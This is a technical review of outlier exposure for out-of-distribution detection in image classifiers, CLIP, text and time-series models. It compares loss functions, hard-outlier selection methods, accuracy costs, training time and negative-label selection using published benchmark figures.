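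$$\Delta f_k(x) = -\eta\, g_k\, \phi(x')^\top\phi(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_k$ is the loss's downward pull on that logit. The product $\phi(x')^\top\phi(x)$ is large when the two images share features.

With the uniform target, the pull is $F_k(x') - 1/K$. If a ten-class network gives the bus a truck probability of 0.9, the pull is 0.8. If the bus also has a feature product of 0.6 with a real truck, the real truck's logit falls by $0.48\eta$. A photograph of gravel with a truck probability of 0.15 and a feature product of 0.05 lowers it by only $0.0025\eta$. Hard outliers tend to have both high class probabilities and shared features, so selecting them increases the risk.

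Training on labelled trucks counteracts the effect of bus outliers on truck recognition. The network may also find features that separate the two, such as a long row of windows, which let it reject buses and still recognise trucks. Accuracy falls when the network has no such features, or when the outliers affect training too strongly for the labelled images to compensate.

Under the uniform target and the extra-class loss, the gradient from an outlier on a class logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so even a hard outlier has a limited effect on each logit. Another advantage of the extra-class loss is that the classifier does not use the outlier output when it picks a label, so a truck that looks like an outlier may be rejected but still have the right label.

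The energy loss has no upper limit on its gradient for an outlier. With $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, the gradient at an energy of −23 has size 36, and each class logit receives a share equal to that class's probability. For a bus at that energy with a truck probability of 0.9, the gradient on the truck logit therefore has size 32.4, or 3.2 after the usual weight of 0.1. The classification loss on a labelled truck can provide an opposing gradient of size at most 1. The energy loss also has a term for ID images, but it counteracts the outlier gradient only after the truck's energy has risen above $m_{\text{in}}$.

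### Separating the loss from the selection

To find the cost of the loss, we can compare a standard classifier with one trained on random outliers. Replacing the random outliers with selected ones then gives the cost of selection. Ming and colleagues (2022) and Jiang and colleagues (2023) report the necessary accuracies for CIFAR-100, in percent:

| Year | Pool | Loss | No outliers | Random outliers | Selected outliers |
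|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ImageNet-RC | Energy | 74.05 | 72.39 | 73.41 (POEM) |
| 2023 | ImageNet-RC | Energy | 75.6 | 72.7 | 72.4 (POEM) |
| 2023 | TI-300K | Energy | 75.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 (POEM) |
| 2023 | ImageNet-RC | Extra-class | 75.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 (NTOM), 74.1 (DOS) |
| 2023 | TI-300K | Extra-class | 75.6 | 75.1 | 74.6 (NTOM), 75.5 (DOS) |

With the extra-class loss, neither the loss nor the selection lowers accuracy by as much as one point. The energy loss lowers accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 points with ImageNet-RC and by 6.9 points with TI-300K. With TI-300K, POEM's selection lowers accuracy by another 5.3 points, and detection was also worse than with random outliers.

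In the POEM paper, selecting outliers recovers some of the accuracy that classifiers lose when trained with the energy loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.39% with standard training, 92.92% with the energy loss and random outliers, and 93.49% with POEM (standard deviation 0.27 points across five runs). POEM therefore lost 0.90 points compared with standard training. NTOM, which uses the extra-class loss, lost only 0.28 points on CIFAR-10.

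The large drop with TI-300K may come from images of classes related to those in CIFAR. These objects appear whole in TI-300K but are often cut off in ImageNet-RC, and each image is sampled more often because the TI-300K pool is so small. Hidden CIFAR images are probably not the cause, since TI-300K was filtered to remove images of CIFAR classes.

### Accuracy after the detector rejects some images

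A deployed system labels only the images its detector accepts, so Chen and colleagues also measured end-to-end accuracy, the share of all ID images that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. Each detector below rejects 5.01% of the ID test images. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the share of these rejected images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

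| ID data | Training | Accuracy | End-to-end accuracy | Correct labels among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.39 | 91.76 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.79 | 91.86 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | SOFL | 95.11 | 91.60 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 95.20 | 91.33 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 75.05 | 73.87 | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 75.28 | 73.74 | 31% |
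| CIFAR-100 | SOFL | 74.37 | 72.62 | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 75.06 | 72.72 | 47% |

ATOM keeps the accuracy of standard training but loses more of it to rejections than ordinary outlier exposure does. Its end-to-end accuracy is half a point lower on CIFAR-10 and a point lower on CIFAR-100. These are single runs, so the half-point gap may be noise.

Some of the difference in accuracy comes from the OOD score. Ordinary outlier exposure rejects images with a low top probability, and the classifier would often mislabel these anyway. ATOM rejects images that resemble outliers, even when the best-fitting class is clear. SOFL also scores images with extra outlier outputs but trains on random outliers, and its accuracy falls between theirs on both datasets. The rest of ATOM's drop in accuracy could come from selecting outliers or from perturbing them, since both are meant to draw the boundary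 more tightly around the ID data. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy for versions of ATOM that use only one of the two.

Perturbing outliers without selecting them can lower accuracy more than selection does. ACET, which perturbs random outliers and uses the uniform target, had a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 91.48%, almost three points below standard training.

End-to-end accuracies are not comparable with ordinary ones. The CIFAR-100 accuracies that Jiang and colleagues list for SOFL, ACET, CCU and ROWL with ImageNet-RC match Chen and colleagues' end-to-end figures after rounding. This makes SOFL, ACET and CCU look less accurate than they are beside methods in the same list whose ordinary accuracy Jiang and colleagues measured. ROWL is unaffected because its end-to-end and ordinary accuracies are the same.

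### Known classes in unfamiliar pictures

Selection may have another drawback that doesn't show up in accuracy on the usual test set. A classifier trained on cats should still label a cat photographed with a different camera or through fog.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one normally and one by outlier exposure, with the uniform target and unselected outliers from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes. They then measured accuracy on pictures of the same classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these shifted images by more than 10%, averaged over three runs.

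The uniform target could plausibly explain this. It narrows the gaps between class logits on images unlike the labelled ones, which may include a cat image from a shifted test set. A small disturbance can then change the predicted class. The choice of outlier pool may matter too, because the outliers come from ImageNet, as do STL-10 and much of CINIC-10. The network could have learned to associate features typical of ImageNet images with having no class. That would not explain errors on the corrupted images, which come from CIFAR-10.

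Li and colleagues also describe a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In a very similar experiment, with the same network and outlier classes, Wan and colleagues found a drop of only 0.4 points, from 95.06% to 94.63%. Accuracy therefore seems to fall much more on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

None of this tests selection. Hard outliers share more features with the known classes, so they could make the problem worse, but they could also teach the network finer distinctions. Chen and colleagues ran their detectors on corrupted images, but only OOD ones, which a detector should reject.

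### Softer labels for outliers

AOE, the method of Wan and colleagues, changes the labels that outliers get. It divides the network's logits for an outlier by a temperature $T > 1$ and uses the softened probabilities as the target:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x')/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x')/T}}$$

Suppose again that the network gives the bus a truck probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. At $T = 2$, the target for "truck" is 0.5, so the pull on the truck logit is 0.4, compared with 0.8 under the uniform target. The network still becomes less confident, but it can keep giving the bus a higher probability for "truck" than for "cat".

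AOE learns $T$ during training, within a range of 1 to 10. One part of the loss pushes the softened probabilities towards a uniform distribution, and the other pulls the network's predictions towards the softened ones. In the experiments, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then fell towards the end of training. AOE adds little computation because it reuses logits the network has already produced.

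#### The margin argument

Wan and colleagues argue that uniform targets flatten predictions too much and so reduce the margin between ID and OOD data. They define this margin, $\Delta$, as the average top probability on ID data minus the average on OOD data. Let $\mu_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ be the average gaps between the two largest logits, and let $v^2$ be the variance of that gap on OOD data. Their bound is

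$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_{\text{ID}}}} - g(\mu_{\text{OOD}}) - \frac{v^2}{2}\,g'(\mu_{\text{OOD}}) + R, \qquad g(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\mu}}$$

where $R$ collects the smaller terms. They interpret the term with $v^2$ as a penalty for flattening too far.

The formula does not support this interpretation. With ten classes and $v = 1$, the two OOD terms together subtract 0.575 when the gap is 2, 0.321 when it is 1 and 0.145 when it is 0, so the bound, leaving $R$ aside, keeps rising as the predictions get flatter. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a smaller value would not prove that the actual margin is smaller. Wan and colleagues show that a finite temperature flattens the logits less than a uniform target does, but this is a better argument that it protects classification than that it improves detection.

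#### What happened to accuracy

Each accuracy is a percentage measured over several runs. OCL adds a class for outliers. DAL and DOE make outliers harder by searching for worst-case changes.

| ID data | Standard | Uniform target | AOE | OCL | DAL | DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06 | 94.63 | 94.79 | 93.83 | 92.95 | 94.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25 | 76.84 | 76.90 | 75.96 | 75.60 | 75.69 |
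| ImageNet-200 | 86.37 | 85.78 | 86.49 | 86.27 | 86.18 | 79.87 |

AOE's accuracy advantage over the uniform target is within the noise on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it gains 0.7 points and recovers all the accuracy lost to outlier exposure. Accuracy may not depend on keeping the resemblance between outliers and classes, though. When Wan and colleagues gave outliers random soft labels on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.10%, slightly above AOE's.

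Harder outliers lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons with the uniform target. The drop of almost six points for DOE on ImageNet-200 is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 3.12 points. DOE also changes the network's weights during training, which could itself lower accuracy.

Wan and colleagues note that AOE helps most when the outliers have something in common with the ID classes. Hard outliers do, so AOE may suit selection, but softening also weakens what the network learns from the hardest ones. For an outlier with a truck probability of 0.99, a fixed target at $T = 2$ reduces the pull from 0.89 to 0.22. When AOE trains the network and temperature together, the push towards an even spread restores some of this pull. Wan and colleagues did not combine AOE with NTOM, POEM or DOS.

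#### A separate output for rejection

In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) try to protect accuracy by modelling OOD data with a small additional output, discarded after training, instead of the main classifier. They mix the features of images from two ID classes and use this output to train the network to give such mixtures shorter feature vectors. The method needs no outlier pool. CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 77.19% to 78.89%. However, its FPR95 on near-OOD images was 51.03%, compared with the 30.73% that Wan and colleagues measured for ordinary outlier exposure on the same benchmark.

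### Training time

Chen and colleagues (2020) and Ming and colleagues (2022) both estimated training times for DenseNet:

| Year | Training | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Standard, no outliers | 2.5 |
| 2020 | Outlier exposure | 5 |
| 2020 | ACET | 17 |
| 2020 | ATOM | 21 |
| 2022 | Energy loss, random outliers | 5.0 |
| 2022 | Energy loss, three times as many random outliers | 8.9 |
| 2022 | NTOM | 7.4 |
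| 2022 | POEM | 10.3 |
| 2022 | POEM, selection stopped early | 7.9 |

Times from different papers are not comparable, because the batches and numbers of outliers differ. None of the methods makes the finished detector slower, since selection stops when training does.

Most of ATOM's extra time probably goes into perturbation. Each epoch, ATOM perturbs 50,000 outliers in five steps, and each step needs a forward pass (computing the network's output) and a backward pass (computing gradients). If a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, perturbation takes as much as about 750,000 forward passes per epoch, compared with 400,000 for scoring the candidates. ACET, which uses perturbation but not selection, took 17 hours.

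POEM took 2.9 hours longer than NTOM, or over 100 extra seconds per epoch. Its regression should not take that long. With 350 features and 200,000 stored vectors, the largest matrix product requires about 25 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in well under a second. Much of the extra time may therefore come from the implementation.

Ming and colleagues reduced POEM's running time by 2.4 hours by stopping selection before training ended, and AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 97.79% to 97.33%. The saving is 45% of the time POEM adds to random selection. They mention that POEM performs well by about epoch 80, but if the added time is spread evenly over the run, selection must have stopped around epoch 55.

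DOS adds a different kind of overhead because it clusters the candidates at every training step. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.384 seconds per step, of which clustering took 0.046 seconds, or 12%. Over the roughly 78,000 steps in 100 epochs, clustering takes about an hour of an eight-hour run. The 12% excludes the forward passes that score the candidates, so selection as a whole takes a larger share of the time.

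Jiang and colleagues argue that faster convergence makes up for the time DOS spends on clustering. DOS reached good detection early in training, while random selection and NTOM were still improving at epoch 100. Stopping at epoch 88 would save as much time as clustering adds. But the classifier still has to finish learning its classes, and the learning rate drops for the last time at epoch 90, so stopping before then could reduce its accuracy.

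### Selection or a larger random batch?

Scoring 400,000 candidates takes 400,000 forward passes per epoch, or 40 million over 100 epochs. In POEM's experiments, each epoch trains on 50,000 ID images and 50,000 outliers. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, this training is equivalent to 300,000 forward passes per epoch. Scoring should therefore more than double the training time, from 5.0 hours to about 11.7.

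NTOM needed only 7.4 hours. Scoring is faster than this count suggests, probably because it can use large batches and doesn't store anything for a backward pass. It can also run in parallel, as Chen and colleagues point out. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

The extra time that selection takes could instead be used to train on more random outliers. Tripling their number added 100,000 outliers per epoch and took 3.9 more hours. At that rate, NTOM's additional 2.4 hours would allow about 62,000 more random outliers per epoch, and POEM's 5.3 hours about 136,000. On CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC, POEM was the better use of time, because it lowered FPR95 by four points while tripling the random outliers barely changed it. NTOM's extra time brought no improvement. The comparison is closer for the early-stopped version of POEM, which reached an AUROC of 97.33%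 in 7.9 hours, against 97.18% in 8.9 hours for the tripled random outliers.

A rough calculation shows when more random outliers are likely to be worth it. Let $h$ be the share of random outliers that still teach the network something, and let $r$ be the time needed to select from one candidate, divided by the time needed to train on one outlier. Selecting $n$ outliers from $N$ candidates takes as long as training on $n + rN$ random ones. If there are enough useful candidates to fill the selection, the random batch contains more useful outliers when

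$$h > \frac{n}{n + rN}$$

From the measured times, $r$ is about 0.15 for NTOM and 0.34 for POEM. With $n$ = 50,000 and $N$ = 400,000, the larger random batch is better if more than about 45% of random outliers are useful for NTOM, or 27% for POEM. This assumes that all useful outliers are equally valuable and that selection finds only useful ones. If selection favours repeated images or hidden ID images, the random batch is better even at a lower share.

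The share of useful outliers also falls during training. Most random outliers are useful at first, when the network can't yet reject them, but few are once their scores approach 1. A larger random batch is therefore more likely to be worthwhile in the early epochs and selection in the later ones, which is the reverse of POEM's early stopping. The losses on ordinary random batches give an estimate of $h$ without extra forward passes.

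## Does selection help pre-trained models, text and other data?

Jiang and colleagues ran the clearest test of selection on a broadly pre-trained model by fine-tuning CLIP with outliers chosen in different ways. CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. DOS, which takes hard outliers from many clusters, again did better than random selection, and greedy selection again did worse. The differences were only a few percentage points because CLIP already made few errors.

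### Fine-tuning CLIP

The ID data and the pool were the same as in their ImageNet-10 experiment with networks trained from scratch. These are the average FPR95 figures over four OOD test sets:

| Outliers | Loss | From scratch | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Extra-class | 28.48 | 5.66 |
| Greedy (NTOM) | Extra-class | 52.55 | 7.44 |
| DOS | Extra-class | 20.71 | 3.41 |
| Random | Uniform target | 23.78 | 4.13 |

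With CLIP, DOS had the lowest FPR95 of the four methods on every test set, and NTOM had the highest. But changing only the loss, while still choosing outliers at random, achieved about two-thirds of DOS's improvement over random selection. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the CLIP results varied between runs. When models were trained from scratch, DOS's standard deviation was 0.77 points, so its 0.72-point lead over ordinary outlier exposure with CLIP could be noise.

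Greedy outlier selection helped CLIP only a little. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ID data alone and scored images with ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, FPR95 was 9.45%. NTOM, which selects outliers greedily, reached 7.44%, only two points better. The energy loss with random outliers did slightly worse than using no outliers, at 10.04%.

To see why good features leave less for selection to gain, suppose the scores of ID and OOD images form two bell curves of equal width, with centres $D$ standard deviations apart. Then

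$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - D)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. From scratch, random outliers correspond to $D = 2.21$ and DOS to 2.46. With CLIP, the values are 3.23 and 3.47. By this measure, DOS separates the curves by an extra quarter of a standard deviation in both cases. This removes almost eight percentage points of error from scratch but only about two with CLIP, where few OOD images still lie near the threshold. Switching to CLIP adds a full standard deviation, four times as much as DOS does. Real scores are less tidy than this, but the calculation suggests that DOS didn't become less effective so much as run out of errors to correct.

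Greedy selection did less harm with CLIP even on this scale, lowering $D$ by 0.14 compared with 0.63 when training from scratch. This may be because CLIP already represents gravel and trucks very differently, so a lopsided set of outliers can't distort its features as much. The two experiments also differ in architecture and length (ten epochs for CLIP, 100 from scratch), so pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

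*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of plant-disease classifiers, points out that the extra-class loss, which NTOM and DOS use, is a practical problem for a fine-tuned model because adding a class disrupts the model's features. The evaluation therefore trains the extra-class version from ImageNet weights, while the uniform-target version continues from the fine-tuned classifier at a much lower learning rate. Because the two versions differ in loss and starting point, comparing them doesn't test selection rules.

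### Making near-boundary images

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generated outliers for CLIP instead of selecting them from a pool. Their method, SynOOD, starts from an ID image, such as a panda. A multimodal language model lists the things around the main object, perhaps bamboo and a railing, and an image generator repaints the picture with these as the subject. Three rounds of gradient steps then adjust the generator's starting noise. Minimizing the loss as printed lowers the picture's energy, so the picture looks more like ID data to a ResNet-50 classifier.

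With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data, FPR95 was 25.40% without fine-tuning, 21.93% after fine-tuning on pictures generated directly from words outside the ID classes, and 14.27% after fine-tuning on SynOOD's pictures. This is good evidence that near-boundary outliers can help a pre-trained model, but closeness to the boundary may not explain the whole improvement. Each SynOOD picture also keeps much of the setting of a real ID image, which may teach the detector to ignore backgrounds.

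The improvement was also uneven. FPR95 fell from 35.59% to 12.12% on Places and from 43.56% to 22.94% on Textures, but stayed near 20.5% on SUN, even though both SUN and Places contain scenes. On the OpenOOD tests, SynOOD lowered FPR95 by 8.6 points on far-OOD images but only 3.1 points on near-OOD ones. DOE and DAL, which make outliers harder in other ways, also helped more on far-OOD images.

Repainting can fail to remove the object, which would leave an ID image among the outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues guard against this in RODEO by discarding any generated image that is too similar to the ID data, as measured by CLIP.

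### Choosing words instead of images

The 25.40% baseline is NegLabel, which detects OOD images with CLIP and no training at all. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with the names of the ID classes and with thousands of "negative" words that describe other things. If $\cos(x, y)$ is the similarity of image $x$ to word $y$, the score is the share of the total weight that falls on class names:

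$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{classes}} e^{\cos(x,y)/0.01}}{\sum_{\text{classes}} e^{\cos(x,y)/0.01} + \sum_{\text{negative words}} e^{\cos(x,w)/0.01}}$$

A low share means the image is probably OOD. The full method splits the words into 100 groups and averages the group scores, so one accidental match has less influence.

The negative words come from WordNet, a large lexical database. NegLabel measures how far each noun and adjective is from the class names and keeps the 10,000 most distant. It uses the 5th percentile of a word's distances to all the classes, so that one odd class name doesn't exclude the word. Confidence-ranked selection would do the reverse and start with the words closest to the classes.

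Jiang, Liu and colleagues varied the selection and the number of words separately, again with ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Negative words | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 random | 34.69 |
| 1,000 most distant | 36.14 |
| 10,000 most distant | 25.40 |
| 20,000 most distant | 26.56 |
| 50,000 most distant | 31.67 |

Choosing distant words lowered FPR95 by nine points when the number of words was the same. Coverage mattered too, since the 1,000 most distant words did slightly worse than 10,000 random ones.

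The rule reverses because the words don't train anything. In outlier exposure, training on a hard image can teach the network to tell it from the ID data. NegLabel keeps CLIP's weights fixed, so a word that resembles a class name only increases the score's denominator whenever an image of that class appears.

Suppose "cat" is the only ID class and "gravel" is always among the negative words. With invented similarities, adding a second negative word changes the scores like this:

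| Image | "gravel" only | with "kitten" | with "lynx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Lynx (OOD) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Gravel (OOD) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Here the cat photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat", 0.29 to "kitten" and 0.27 to "lynx". The lynx photograph has 0.27, 0.25 and 0.30. Adding "kitten" makes the cat photograph look more like an outlier than the lynx photograph, while adding "lynx" separates the two almost perfectly. A rule based on distance excludes both words because both are close to "cat". It therefore loses some useful near-boundary words along with the harmful ones, which may partly explain why NegLabel does so much worse on near-OOD images. Li, Jiang and colleagues measured its FPR95 at 74.74% on near-OOD images and 25.73% on far-OOD images.

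Jiang, Liu and colleagues also give a simplified calculation. Suppose an ID image matches each of $M$ negative words with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with probability $p_2$, independently, and the detector just counts matches. For large $M$,

$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

With $M$ = 10,000, $p_1$ = 1% and $p_2$ = 1.5%, FPR95 is about 0.3%. If class-like words raise $p_1$ to 1.3%, FPR95 rises to about 46%. Real words overlap in meaning, so the independence assumption exaggerates both the benefit of more words and the sensitivity to $p_1$. The calculation still shows how a small rise in accidental matches can cancel the benefit of a long list.

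#### Dropping the distance rule

*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* criticises this distance rule because distance between feature vectors need not match difference in meaning. Its method keeps the 12,000 words with the closest neighbours in the corpus, regardless of how near they are to the class names. It then subtracts an estimate of the weight that comes from hidden class-like words. On the same ImageNet test, its FPR95 was 22.37%, three points lower than NegLabel's.

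The method changes the selection and the score together, but the new selection probably accounts for most of the gain. To imitate class-like words, the method adds very slight noise to the class names themselves. If $A$ is the total weight on the class names and $B$ the average weight on the selected words, the score within one group is then nearly

$$\frac{aA}{aA + B - bA}$$

With 1,000 classes, 120 words in each group and an assumed class-like share of one half, $a \approx 0.0042$ and $b = 0.0005$. Both this score and NegLabel's rise whenever $A/B$ rises, so within a group the correction barely changes how images rank, and FPR95 depends only on the ranking. Averaging over groups could still make some difference.

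The source of the words mattered far more than either rule. When a list of common English words replaced WordNet, FPR95 rose to 48.06% for NegLabel and 42.78% for the debiased method. On iNaturalist, which contains photographs of living things, NegLabel's FPR95 rose from 1.91% to 65.43%, probably because the list leaves out most species.

### Text

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, built a text detector that can use any number of outliers, including none. They varied the number of auxiliary texts but not the rule for choosing them. Their main test uses a language model that summarises BBC news articles. The detector computes a squared distance $d^2$ between a new text's features and those of the training texts, and treats distant texts as OOD. Its loss on an auxiliary text is $-\log(1-e^{-d^2})$, so the pull on $d^2$ has size

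$$\frac{1}{e^{d^2}-1}$$

The loss gradient with respect to $d^2$ is about 1,400 times as large for a hard text with $d^2 = 0.1$ as for an easy one with $d^2 = 5$. The loss therefore gives hard outliers more weight without a selection step, but it can't make up for hard texts missing from the sample.

Without outliers in training, average FPR95 over four OOD test sets was 4.67%. Training with 10,000 web texts as outliers lowered it to 0.11%. On Reddit posts and chat dialogues, most of the methods that Hofmann, Huber and colleagues compared were nearly perfect with as few as eight auxiliary texts. So if the OOD data look very different from the ID data, a few outliers can be enough, even if they aren't hard.

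For English-to-French translation, training on 100,000 auxiliary texts lowered the average FPR95 over eight test sets from 75.25% to 49.40%, but the effect varied widely between sets. FPR95 fell from 91.07% to 11.63% on translations of the Koran, but rose from 61.55% to 79.79% on medical texts and from 89.19% to 95.91% on legal texts. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues warn that auxiliary data unlike the eventual OOD data can put the boundary in the wrong place. Selecting harder texts from the same source wouldn't necessarily fix that.

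Intent detection, where an assistant works out which of its supported requests a user is making, similarly requires recognizing unsupported requests. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) covers 150 intents and provides 1,200 out-of-scope queries, 100 of them for training. Some are likely to be hard, because crowd workers wrote them for a supported intent but they matched none of the supported intents. Others came from prompts designed to produce out-of-scope queries. Only about 69% of the responses to those prompts were out of scope, so without checking, the rest would have been mislabeled as outliers.

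The dataset has one fixed set of training outliers, so it offers no comparison between hard and random queries. These text experiments don't show whether hard examples would work better than random ones for intent detectors or for language models trained to abstain.

### Time series

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come closer to comparing near and far outliers, though they don't vary a selection rule. They used 158 datasets of signals such as heart recordings, motion and sound. Each dataset served in turn as ID data. Near-OOD data are other datasets of the same kind of signal, and far-OOD data are different kinds. To avoid training and testing on the same sort of shift, they trained on far outliers for the near-OOD test and on near outliers for the far-OOD test. MixOE, in the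 last column, adds variety by blending examples. The figures are FPR95:

| Archive | Training outliers | OOD test data | No outliers | With outliers | With MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR (one variable) | Far | Near | 12.91 | 12.56 | 12.54 |
| UCR (one variable) | Near | Far | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| UEA (several variables) | Far | Near | 6.05 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| UEA (several variables) | Near | Far | 3.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

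Far outliers improved near-OOD detection in both archives, so outliers can help detect OOD data near the ID data without being near it themselves. Near outliers made far-OOD detection worse in UEA. This looks like a theoretically possible failure in which a detector learns to reject nearby outliers but accepts more distant inputs. However, the near outliers were also far fewer and less varied than the far ones. Detection worsened only for a mixed group of less common signal types, where FPR95 rose from 1.32% to 5.55%, while all five of the larger groups improved slightly. MixOE more than reversed the average decline, which suggests that a lack of variety did more harm than nearness.

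These results come from a loss designed for time series, which trains the network to separate auxiliary signals from ID ones. Ordinary outlier exposure with the uniform target did very badly, with FPR95 between 69% and 76%. On near-OOD data, it was worse than a standard classifier trained without outliers, by about 6 points on UCR and 14 on UEA. Even with the better loss, training with outliers lowered the classification F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 82.53% to 79.14% on UCR and from 81.74% to 80.73% on UEA.
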